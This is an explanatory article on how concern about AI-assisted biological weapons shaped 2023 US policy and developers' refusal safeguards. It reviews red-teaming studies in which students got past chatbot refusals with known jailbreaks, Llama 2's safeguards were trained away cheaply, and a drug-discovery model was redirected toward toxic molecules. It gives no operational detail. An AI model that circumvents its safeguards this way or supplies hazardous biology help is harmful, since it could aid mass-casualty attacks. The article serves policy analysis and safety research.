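# Biological misuse concern in 2023 United States policy and its effect on AI model safeguards

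## Language models, refusals and biological weapons before the 2023 hearings

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word from a very large amount of text, and can then answer questions, write code and hold a conversation. The American company OpenAI brought such a model to the general public when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. These models learn from scientific papers and textbooks, among other text, and during 2023 developers, researchers and officials warned policymakers in Washington that a chatbot might soon help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. In October of that year, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the largest models to report their test results to the federal government and listed biological weapons first among the risks it named. Developers meanwhile built safeguards, which are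 measures that stop a model from giving harmful help, and gave biology special attention. It is harder to tell how much of this policy caused than the order of events suggests, because both the concern and the first safeguards predate the hearings.

### How a chatbot came to refuse

OpenAI trains its GPT models in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word, which gives it knowledge but does not teach it to withhold any. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, describes the second stage, in which the model learns to refuse some requests. Human trainers write example answers, which the model learns to imitate. The trainers then rank several of the model's answers to the same request, and OpenAI uses the rankings to train a separate reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate an answer. In a process called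 reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model scores the GPT model's answers, and the GPT model is adjusted to produce answers that score well. If OpenAI tells its trainers to prefer refusals for some class of request, the GPT model learns to refuse that class.

Human rankings gave OpenAI only rough control over its models' behavior. An early version of GPT-4 refused innocuous requests, and it also behaved in undesirable ways where OpenAI had given the trainers incomplete instructions. OpenAI therefore added feedback from an AI. A copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each answer as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, forbidden content, or a safe answer. Training then rewarded refusals of requests that OpenAI knew to be harmful and answers to requests that it knew to be safe. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into harmless ones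 that looked almost the same, so that the chatbot would learn to tell them apart.

OpenAI also used safeguards outside the model. Its usage policy listed prohibited uses. Classifiers, separate models that label text as allowed or forbidden, flagged possible violations, and human reviewers checked the results. Users who kept sending forbidden requests could get a warning, a suspension or a ban. The filter OpenAI described for the training text targeted erotic material, not hazardous science, so GPT-4 learned biology in full, and OpenAI later trained it to withhold some of what it had learned.

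A jailbreak is an input written to make a model answer what its developer trained it to refuse. *Jailbroken* (2023) traces such failures to two general causes: safety training competes with the training that makes a model helpful, and it covers a narrower range of inputs than the general training does. A refusal that stops an ordinary user, who asks once in plain words and gives up, may not stop a determined user, who keeps trying and needs to succeed only once. Refusal that holds against the determined user is called robust refusal, and OpenAI did not claim it for GPT-4. The company had trained the model on its own trainers' attempts to get around the safeguards, and reported that this helped but did not solve the problem.

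### Why biology

Chatbots can also help with fraud and malware, which are far more common than biological attacks, so the priority given to biology needs justification. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offered one in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Unlike most weapons, a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Materials had also become easier to get as synthetic DNA grew cheaper and laboratory kits and equipment became standard, which eroded a barrier that had protected the public without anyone having to maintain it. That leaves know-how as the remaining barrier. If it is what still stops people, an assistant that answers follow-up questions matters more for biology than for a weapon that requires a scarce metal. Anthropic describes the scenario as low probability but high impact.

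The post dates from 2025, but most of its argument predates chatbots. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* describes a view that already dominated policy discussion of synthetic biology, the field that tries to make organisms easier to engineer. In this view, cheap DNA, genome data on the open internet and a general "de-skilling" would put biology within reach of malicious amateurs. The paper questions this view and identifies five "myths" in such discussions.

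Their doubt, like most doubt on this subject, concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down. It includes knowing by eye when a reaction has gone far enough, and the small departures from a written procedure that everyone in a laboratory makes but nobody records. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of weapons programmes at George Mason University, has made the fullest case for its importance. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2015) describes weapons development as slow, expensive and usually disappointing, even when well funded. In an earlier article of the same title, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that small groups face the same constraints as large state programmes, and that secrecy adds to the difficulty because people in hiding cannot freely learn from one another. She does not think AI removes the obstacle, because in her view, as summarised by George Mason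 University (2024), new tools require new expertise.

The size of the threat depends partly on whether she is right. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* describes how this dilemma arose at a workshop on synthetic biology. If tacit knowledge still matters, outsiders cannot easily use the science and the threat is smaller, but if engineering has overcome that barrier, they can and the threat grows. The 2023 argument was the same, with chatbots in place of engineering. Enthusiasm and alarm therefore tend to rise together, because anyone who advertises a tool that makes biology easy for beginners accepts the premise behind the alarm.

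Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, made the question easier to analyze by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes "somatic" knowledge, such as the muscle memory of handling a pipette; "weak" tacit knowledge, which people could put into words but mostly have not; and "communal" knowledge, which is spread across specialists in different fields. He expected a chatbot to help little with somatic knowledge but thought it might help considerably with the other two.

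Later evidence is mixed, roughly as this division would predict. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote multiple-choice questions meant to be obscure to anyone without hands-on experience or contacts in the field. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested scored above 63%, the baseline for a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Multiple-choice questions, however, can test only knowledge that someone has put into words. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out fairly basic procedures, and it saw no benefit from its model. The participants with only the internet also did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a weaker barrier than many supposed. Eight people are too few to settle that question. In the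 far larger trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), novices rated YouTube more helpful than any chatbot.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much better a person can do a task with an AI model than without it. Suppose thirty people who have never baked bread each attempt a loaf, fifteen using the internet and fifteen using the internet and a chatbot. Six of the internet-only bakers and nine of the chatbot users produce something edible. The uplift is three loaves in fifteen, or 20 percentage points. Someone who watched only the chatbot users would see a 60% success rate and might credit the chatbot with all of it.

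Now suppose that two people in each group burn a hand on the oven. The chatbot's marginal risk of burns is zero, although two of its users got hurt, because marginal risk is the risk that a technology adds to what existing tools already make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied the idea to models that anyone can download, comparing them with closed models and web search. It found that most past studies of misuse, in biosecurity and several other fields, had not clearly assessed marginal risk.

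Both measures need a comparison group. A transcript of alarming chatbot output doesn't have one, and nearly all the evidence in 2022 and 2023 was closer to such a transcript than to a controlled trial.

### A drug-discovery model and its scoring

One of the two best-known early warnings came from a drug-discovery program rather than a chatbot. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina drug-discovery company, to its biennial conference on the security implications of new science, to speak on how AI for finding drugs might be misused. The company's program proposed new molecules and scored them, rewarding predicted effect against a disease and penalizing predicted toxicity. For the talk, its scientists changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity as well. In under six hours,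 the program produced 40,000 molecules that scored above the threshold they had set. These included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the model predicted would be more toxic than the known agents. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described the episode in a 2022 paper, *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, but withheld the details of the method.

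Nobody made any of the molecules, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out, and making a weapon takes more than a prediction of toxicity. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley observed at the time that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found theory and practice to differ. She said regulation might be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help to build a weapon. A later review, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, reasonably concludes that the episode showed how easily specialists can redirect such a program, but did not establish how toxic the particular molecules are. The episode also showed nothing about what novices could do, since the people running the program were professional drug designers.

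Ekins and his co-authors briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ekins dates the White House's interest to March 2022, a year before GPT-4. A program of this kind doesn't converse with users, so it can't refuse a request in conversation, and anyone who has the software can change the scoring. They therefore proposed controls on access, including waiting lists that would let a provider check users' credentials and an online interface in place of free download. They also proposed a hotline for reporting suspicious work and better ethics training.

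### What OpenAI's testers found

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI spent the following months testing it before release. The company recruited more than 50 outside experts for red-teaming, in which people test a system by trying to attack or misuse it. Their fields included chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. They worked with early versions of the model and versions with some safeguards. Part of their work was to test whether GPT-4 could give useful information to someone seeking nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI published the results in both the system card and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

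The testers compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on a set of questions and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main risk was the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it to non-experts, and that people without formal scientific training stood to gain most. In biology and chemistry, the model could rework some published biochemical compounds and identify mutations that change how a pathogen causes disease, but the testers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. Many answers were too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and longer answers were wrong more often. OpenAI also wrote that making a weapon requires more than information and that access to GPT-4 was not sufficient by itself.

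This was an early uplift comparison of sorts, but it provides limited evidence. OpenAI did not report how many questions were asked or how many people asked them, and it measured time spent on research, not whether anyone's plan would have worked. Lauren Kahn, a tester then at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that she had spent about ten hours with the model, mostly a version without safeguards, and "didn't think it was that scary". Kahn studies military conflict, however, so her view is weak evidence about biology. Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, adds that there was no rigorous comparison of GPT-4's speed with other methods. John Burden, a Cambridge researcher who had signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for a would-be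 attacker. He was more worried about the time a model could save.

Before release, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse direct requests for illicit advice and added new classifiers to its monitoring. It reported that the model's tendency to comply with requests for forbidden content had fallen by 82% compared with GPT-3.5. That figure covers every kind of forbidden content, and the GPT-4 system card gives no separate figure for biology or chemistry, so readers in March 2023 could not tell how often the model refused the requests that would worry Congress a few months later. OpenAI acknowledged that jailbreaks still worked and that the underlying capabilities remained latent in the model. It wrote that as models improved, it would become "critical to achieve extremely high degrees of reliability" in the safeguards. A leading developer had thus made robust refusal a stated goal before the hearings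 and the order.

### Wider access and a higher ceiling

The two warnings concerned different kinds of AI model, which Sandbrink distinguished in June 2023. He argued that language models may make biological misuse accessible to more people by gathering scattered knowledge, explaining it at a beginner's level, raising points the beginner did not know to ask about, and helping when an experiment goes wrong. Even a false impression that the work has become easy could do harm, because more people would try it and one of them might succeed. Biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data such as gene or protein sequences, may raise the ceiling of harm by helping skilled people design things not found in nature. Sandbrink feared that these might one day include pathogens worse than any natural one, and agents so predictable that states might want them after finding biological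 weapons too unreliable to use. He expected chatbots eventually to operate design tools for beginners, which would give more people access to these more dangerous capabilities.

He called the risks "still largely speculative". In 2023 the design tools mostly handled proteins with simple, single functions, and very few people want to cause a pandemic.

The distinction matters for safeguards because a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can train it to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, and close accounts. Developers of biological design tools often publish them for anyone to download, and users can then remove any built-in protections. Refusal therefore mainly addresses the access problem. The executive order would set a separate reporting threshold for models trained on biological data, but the number of tools has grown. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites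 a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before. Sandbrink's preferred remedy for both classes of model was a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA screen their orders.

For language models, he wanted evidence first, especially studies designed to measure how much they help compared with the internet. After testing Claude with biosecurity experts, Anthropic was already willing to forecast that the effects were "likely small today" but could become serious within two to three years. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) quotes this forecast.

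## The first demonstrations of hazardous answers, 2023

Sandbrink had asked for studies that measured how much a chatbot helps compared with the internet. Three easier studies appeared between June and October 2023. In each, people asked models for dangerous biological information and the researchers reported on the answers.

An alarming answer from a model can serve as evidence for three claims. The weakest is that the model gives hazardous information. A stronger one is that the information is accurate and hard to find elsewhere. The strongest is that a person would get further with the model than without it, which is called uplift. A model can give hazardous facts without providing uplift if a web search finds the same facts or if the person's main obstacle is laboratory skill. Much of the disagreement over these studies came from readers who took evidence for the weakest claim as evidence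 of uplift.

### A classroom hour at MIT

The earliest of the three took place in "Safeguarding the Future", a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, conceived the exercise, and *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes it. Non-scientist students and instructors formed three groups of three or four people, and anyone with graduate training in the sciences did not take part. The participants had heard experts discuss biological risk, so they were familiar with the idea of a deliberate pandemic, but they had no relevant technical background. Each group had one hour and one computer to try to get chatbots to guide them through planning a pandemic. They questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and other chatbots, some of them open-source.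 The study's data are the groups' reports of what they had learned and how hard it had been to get answers.

Beginners spent an hour questioning the chatbots, which named four viruses that experts also consider among the most threatening and answered questions about how someone might obtain them. Refusals barely slowed the beginners down. Two groups met occasional refusals and got past them with jailbreaks already in circulation, and the third met none. Soice and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback was an inadequate safeguard. OpenAI had published no refusal rate for biology, so the result was useful, though rough.

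Soice and colleagues judged that the chatbots had pointed to the same published papers an expert would have chosen, but had missed a serious practical difficulty with one of the viruses. None of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. They wrote that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics". They attributed this mostly to how little was publicly known about which viruses could start a pandemic, and less to the limits of the models. Their forecast that chatbots would make such viruses widely accessible therefore depended on someone first credibly identifying one.

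The exercise could not show uplift because no group worked with the internet alone. The students could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, so the results do not separate what the chatbots supplied from what the web supplied. Nobody attempted any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits, calling their study a "qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous set of pre-registered experiments". They published it because they found the results worrying enough to act on.

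Some press coverage dropped the caveats. The Decoder's headline, *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*, went well beyond the paper, since nobody had created anything. Axios' *Another AI threat* (2023) was more careful and noted that designing a virus on a screen differs from making one in a laboratory. Nazish Jeffery of the Federation of American Scientists told Science|Business, a research-policy news service, that the average person lacks the necessary laboratory skills, which take years to acquire. Oliver Crook, who develops biological design tools at Oxford, told the same outlet that he worried about PhD-level scientists gaining access to fields they had not worked in before, rather than about high school students. If Crook is right, the MIT exercise tested the wrong people, because it excluded everyone with that kind of training.

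### Anthropic's 150 hours with experts

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, published on July 26, 2023, describes more than 150 hours of work over six months with biosecurity experts, who learned to converse with the company's model, jailbreak it and assess its answers. The experts used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that covered the public product. The test was therefore closer to a measure of the model's knowledge than of what an ordinary customer could have obtained from it.

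The experts and the company first defined which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. This improved on the classroom exercise because causing harm usually requires combining many correct pieces of information, so a single frightening answer is weak evidence of danger.

Anthropic reported that its model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas studied, but not in all of them. Larger models seemed more capable, and the company expected access to tools to help them further. It concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone, and do some things they otherwise couldn't. It thought both effects were growing relatively fast, so it forecast that a risk still small in 2023 might become real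 two to three years after the post, between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

Anthropic asserted all three claims, including uplift, but published no evidence for any of them. The post mentions quantitative evaluations but does not give scores, list the areas in which the model did well, or say how many experts took part. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish and shared its findings with government and other laboratories. That choice is defensible, since details of where a model is reliable would help the people Anthropic was worried about, but everyone else had to take the conclusion on trust. The post also reports no comparison with using the internet alone. It describes measuring the speedup over a search engine as a "very important experiment" for the future, so the statement about the internet seems to rest on expert judgment. Anthropic later ran small controlled studies, and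 according to its *Strategic warning for AI risk*, novices got some uplift but their plans still contained critical mistakes.

The forecast nevertheless spread quickly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presented it to a Senate subcommittee that July. In the autumn it was repeated by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up that summer. The Forum's *AI Red Teaming* (2023) collects case studies of its members' own exercises. The Stack's *OpenAI, peers warn in Red Team report that AI could support "misuse" of biology* reported the Forum's warning that future models "could accelerate a bad actor's efforts to misuse biology" within 36 months, the same words Anthropic had used in July. A policymaker who heard the warning from Anthropic, Amodei and the Forum might have counted three sources, but all three were probably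 relying on the same unpublished evidence.

Developers also had evidence that the public could not see. Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific told a Senate forum in December that his firm had been working with developers of language models since February. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), he says this work included red-teaming and controlled experiments.

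### An open-weight model with its refusals trained away

Anthropic could monitor its public model and change it after a bad result. Meta had given up that control over Llama 2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters (weights) and run or retrain it. In October, Gopal and colleagues (2023) tested how this affects safeguards and published the results as *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* Esvelt drafted this paper too, and several of its authors worked at SecureBio, a biosecurity organization with which he is affiliated.

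Seventeen people with college to graduate-level knowledge of biology took part in a hackathon that gave each of them one to three hours. They asked two versions of the largest Llama 2 model, side by side, how to obtain and release a historical pandemic virus. The "Base" version had Meta's safeguards, while the "Spicy" version had been further trained to remove them and given some extra training on virology. Participants made their pretended malicious intent as obvious as possible and searched the web for papers that the models mentioned. The researchers compared the chat logs with a checklist of necessary information that they had compiled from public sources.

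Base usually refused. Spicy gave some participants nearly all the key information, and all but one of them found it much more helpful. Nobody finished with a plan that the researchers considered completely feasible, though several made what the paper calls "impressive progress". One participant said the papers and reference numbers Spicy supplied were often fake but still a good way to start looking. The researchers' own trials of the model went better, provided the user could recognize and ignore wrong answers, which novices are least able to do.

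The study is good evidence about safeguards. One version of the model refused to provide hazardous information and the other provided it, and the training that made the difference cost about $200. Gopal and colleagues estimated that renting the computers to train such a model from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million, which a malicious person wouldn't need to spend if a company had already published one.

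The study is much weaker evidence about uplift, because someone whom Base refuses can still use the internet. The researchers compared a chatbot that would discuss the topic with one that wouldn't, but included no group that had only the web. Their checklist also came from public sources, so a high score could not show that the model knew anything hard to find elsewhere.

Within days, jefftk (2023), a colleague at SecureBio, argued in a personal blog post, *Public Weights?*, that it was unclear which of two claims the paper was making. One was that publishing weights lets others strip out the safeguards, which he thought it demonstrated "pretty well". The other was that, without safeguards, current models already help people toward causing a pandemic. He pointed out that if the team had only wanted to know whether the model would answer, they could have asked it themselves. A hackathon tests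 whether a model helps people learn, and for that he wanted a comparison group with no language model. He guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance at only 17%. Even that comparison would be imperfect, he added, because outside a hackathon people can take a class, read textbooks or pay someone to answer their questions.

### The argument over the missing baseline

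The most thorough criticism came from the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, whose post *Propaganda or Science* (2023) followed up every citation on biological risk in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, the policy paper that had quoted Anthropic's forecast. The post argues that such evidence should show both that a model provides information people can't easily get by other means and that a lack of information is what holds back a would-be attacker. It draws a comparison with nuclear weapons, where the main obstacle is probably refined uranium rather than knowledge of physics, so governments can control uranium without restricting physics textbooks.

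1a3orn found only one experiment among the citations, the MIT exercise, and it failed the first of these tests because nobody had looked for the same facts with a search engine. After a handful of searches, the blogger reported that most of the alarming material was easy for a non-expert to find. This wasn't a controlled comparison either, since someone who has just read the paper already knows what to search for. 1a3orn rated Anthropic's statements as the best evidence cited, and "more than zero", but objected that nobody outside the company could inspect the data. The blogger also asked whether the experts had spent 150 hours trying to find the same things online as well, and whether the model would still have helped someone who owned biology textbooks.

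The post also complains that none of this research, setting aside Anthropic's unseen data, could have shown that open models are safe. This is slightly overstated, because the classroom exercise and the hackathon would both have produced reassuring results if the chatbots had known no biology. But neither could have shown that a knowledgeable chatbot adds nothing to what people can already find on the web, which was the possibility in dispute.

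1a3orn also noted that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, had funded Gopal and colleagues' study, given SecureBio about $1.4 million, and supported Sandbrink and the institute behind the policy paper. The post suggests that Open Philanthropy either overlooked the lack of control groups or paid for studies to cite in support of a ban it already wanted. A shared funder may help explain why the same few studies kept citing one another. It doesn't make their results false, and the lack of a control group would be a flaw regardless of who funded the work.

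Some readers accepted the point about controls but still thought *Propaganda or Science* understated the danger. The post had weighed the benefits of open models against the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. One reader noted that people in biosecurity think the worst cases could kill billions or end civilization, and added that a model good enough to speed up cancer research could probably help with weapons too. Another pointed out that the policy paper had not proposed banning existing models. The paper asked developers to assess the risks first and to be willing to withhold a model if the risks outweighed the benefits.

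Gopal and colleagues answered the objection that everything was already on the internet by arguing that a model explains the information to non-experts, saves them from combing through many pages, and lets them judge quickly whether an idea is feasible. They did not claim that models provide information nobody could otherwise obtain. jefftk similarly argued that the relevant facts are scattered across the internet and that most people would struggle to assemble them, though an experienced virologist on call could guide them through the process.

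This is a serious answer, because a public fact can still be out of reach for someone who doesn't know it exists, and counting public facts misses that. But a trial can test whether assembly is the obstacle. If it is, people with only a search engine should do clearly worse than people with a language model, and no one had published a test of that. 1a3orn rewrote the paper's paragraph with "Google search" in place of language models, and it read as an equally good argument against search engines.

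One of the paper's authors conceded more when the paper was discussed on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was "quite uncertain" whether Llama 2's convenience outweighed its errors when compared with Google, and thought that a controlled study, like one the research organization RAND was then running, could help. He wrote that the paper's central claim concerned future models. His main critic in the thread asked what purpose a small, uncontrolled study of current models then served. The critic also doubted that better instructions would get novices very far, because he had found when trying to teach his children to cook that even scrambled eggs took experience. The author expected future models to teach laboratory skills too. Like Sandbrink, he feared that uncensored chatbots would lead more people to try.

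The team revised the paper on November 1, changing the abstract's warning about releasing "advanced foundation models" to one about "future, more capable" models. They also stated that the extra virology training had not appeared to change the model's performance. This mattered because, if the training had supplied the answers, the model would have been working partly as an index to published papers. 1a3orn objected that the paper contained no experiment comparing the model before and after that training. Evidence remained thin in 2024, when Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues reported in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* that they had found few published studies. The two small studies with control groups had found no statistically significant improvement.

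### Four remedies

The proposed remedies depend on uplift to different degrees. Soice and colleagues wanted developers to leave the most dangerous papers out of the training data. Even if jailbroken, a model could not provide or reason with information it lacked. Their preliminary assessment was that removing less than 1% of the publications in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. They accepted that models would become less useful in virology and a few neighboring fields. However, someone could retrain an open-weight model on the missing papers. 1a3orn used Gopal and colleagues' revision to argue against them on this point, saying that if extra virology training had made no difference to Llama 2, a model built without virology should be safe to release. But that training cost only about $20, and Llama 2 may already have contained much of the information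 in the papers, so the result is weak evidence for either side.

Soice and colleagues also wanted outside specialists to test every new model larger than GPT-3 before its public release. If size means the number of parameters, this rule would not have covered the Llama 2 model used in the hackathon, which has 70 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Anthropic likewise called for impartial third parties who could handle sensitive information. Science|Business noted that no independent body was checking the companies' work at the time. Testing is justified even if nobody has yet demonstrated uplift, because its purpose is to find out whether there is any.

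Their third proposal was universal screening of synthetic DNA, in which suppliers check orders against an up-to-date database of hazards. They also wanted contract laboratories to check the samples customers send them. Experts had recognized the importance of screening since 2006, and it works the same way whether a customer learned biology from a model, a search engine or a university. Of all the proposals, it comes closest to restricting dangerous materials while leaving information available. Esvelt had a stake in the idea because he was affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which provides such screening, but Sandbrink had made the same recommendation.

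Gopal and colleagues argued that even perfect safeguards would fail once anyone could retrain the model, so keeping the weights of highly capable models from spreading was necessary, though not sufficient. They proposed liability rather than an outright ban. Developers who released weights, or failed to protect them from theft, would be liable for any catastrophe above a set threshold of deaths or economic damage, whoever caused it, much as owners of nuclear plants are. Insurance would be compulsory, and premiums would rise with a model's biological capabilities, so a developer whose model had none would pay little. They expected the European Union's proposed AI Act to place liability instead on the unknown person who had removed the safeguards. Their critic on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why an AI company should be liable when a search engine that leads people to the same genetic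 data is not.

The case for restricting open models depends on uplift more than the case for the other remedies does, because if open models add little to what is already on the internet, restricting them gives up useful research for almost no safety. Even jefftk, who thought the danger would likely arrive within a few years, wrote that it would be a "massive loss of potential" if only a few heavily regulated organizations offered language models. He saw no way to avoid both that outcome and widespread destruction unless someone invented safeguards that others could not simply train away.

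## What Congress heard in 2023

Congress first heard the warning on March 8, 2023, before any of these studies existed and six days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Jason Matheny told a Senate committee that AI might help design advanced biological weapons. Matheny runs RAND, a nonprofit research organization that manages research centers for the federal government, and previously led White House policy on technology and national security. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, raised biological risks in May, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did so in July. Amodei cited Matheny as having similar concerns, though the two were mostly worried about misuse by different people.

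### Matheny on hostile states

In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, Matheny (2023) recommended eight actions to the Senate's homeland security committee. The last was to spend more on biosecurity and biodefense, because AI might be used to design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones. In his answers to questions, printed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he cited AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an early sign that AI could speed up other sciences. He then said he worried about states with fewer taboos than democracies against misusing biotechnology, and named China.

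In Sandbrink's terms, Matheny was describing a higher ceiling of harm rather than wider access. He did not propose chatbot refusals, which would do little to stop a government with its own laboratories and models. Besides biodefense, he suggested tracking where powerful computing hardware goes and considering a regulatory framework for AI.

His argument that AI could widen access was about hacking. He said that if language models could write software at scale, many more people might be able to mount attacks that only states could mount in 2023. He also thought the potential for misuse was a reason to be "especially cautious about open sourcing large language models". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, replied that open-sourcing was one way to get the transparency he wanted. By July, Blumenthal was asking witnesses about the dangers of open-sourcing.

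The warning had a small audience. Republican senators stayed away because the Democratic chairman would not let their witness, the psychologist Jordan Peterson, testify by video, and much of the discussion was about bias, privacy and jobs. Matheny repeated the warning on April 19 to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) quotes him as saying that large models could be applied to "very capable biological weapons". In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) said the most likely scenario involved models stolen from the United States or built with American technology. Better security and export controls would address that scenario regardless of which questions the models refused to answer.

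### Altman's threshold

Altman testified on May 16 before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which Blumenthal chaired. Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Altman proposed an American or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported. The agency could decide which systems needed a license based on the computing power they used, but Altman preferred to base the decision on what they could do.

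Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia pressed OpenAI CEO Sam Altman to say which capabilities his licensing proposal would cover. The Washington Times (2023) described Altman as reluctant, and he prefaced his answer with "in the spirit of just opining". He suggested a model that could manipulate people's behavior or beliefs, then added that "a model that could help create novel biological agents would be a great threshold". The law firm Pillsbury included the biological test in its summary of his proposal. After the hearing, he gave a reporter a similar answer, listing an AI that could design new pathogens as an example of "scary AI" (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*).

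Altman was giving an example of a capability that should bring a model under regulation. He did not claim that GPT-4 had it or say when a model might. Because he specified "novel," a model that explained a known pathogen to a beginner would not have met his threshold, although Amodei would describe that danger in July. A capability threshold tracks the danger directly, but it requires a test that shows when a model has crossed it. Computing power is a cruder guide, but a regulator can measure it without such a test.

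Biology was a small part of that day's hearing. Near the end, Blumenthal remarked that the hearing had not dealt with national security at all, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*.

In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) told the subcommittee in writing that GPT-4 refuses requests for disallowed content more than 99% of the time. The figure covered everything OpenAI prohibited, and Altman gave no separate one for weapons. An average over requests is also a poor measure of whether a determined user would eventually succeed. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a known jailbreak may work far more than 1% of the time. The MIT exercise, published the following month, found that beginners could get past the refusals within an hour.

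### Amodei's argument, step by step

Amodei appeared before the same subcommittee on July 25 with two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Four days earlier, seven companies including Anthropic had made voluntary commitments at the White House that covered testing for biosecurity risks. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, set out the fullest version of the biological warning that Congress heard that year:

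1. Some steps in using biology to cause harm require expert knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks.
2. The AI systems of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".
3. AI is improving quickly and predictably.
4. Extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years suggests a substantial risk that they will supply everything still missing, "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

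He concluded that this could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack.

Many skeptics would accept that some of the knowledge is hard to find, and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes much the same point in her work on failed weapons programs. It is less clear how a model trained on text could have acquired that knowledge. If someone had written it down, "cannot be found on Google" probably means that it is scattered or hard to recognize, and a patient searcher might still assemble it. Otherwise, the model would have had to infer it. That is possible but would need evidence, and Amodei understandably didn't tell a public hearing which steps he meant. Materials, equipment and practical skill are also barriers.

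The claim about the models of 2023 rested on Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts, and the company had not published the scores from that work. Amodei offered any senator a private briefing and said that officials who had already received one found the results unsettling. Their reaction is some evidence that the results were not trivial, but it was based on Anthropic's results rather than an independent test. The admission that the models' help was unreliable also matters a good deal, because the novices Amodei was worried about are the least able to spot a wrong answer.

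He estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, while their speed doubled every one to two years and algorithmic efficiency roughly doubled every year. Together, his figures imply that power would grow about 6- to 20-fold a year. Over his forecast period of two to three years, it would grow between about 32-fold (two years at the slow rate) and 8,000-fold (three years at the fast rate).

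That is a very wide range, and the formula measures what goes into a model, so it doesn't give the point at which a model can troubleshoot a particular laboratory procedure. Amodei's example was that two years earlier people had thought it absurd that an AI could tell a good joke, but chatbots now often did. Although this is good evidence that AI was improving fast, it gives little reason to think anyone could predict when a given ability would arrive, because the people in his example had got it wrong.

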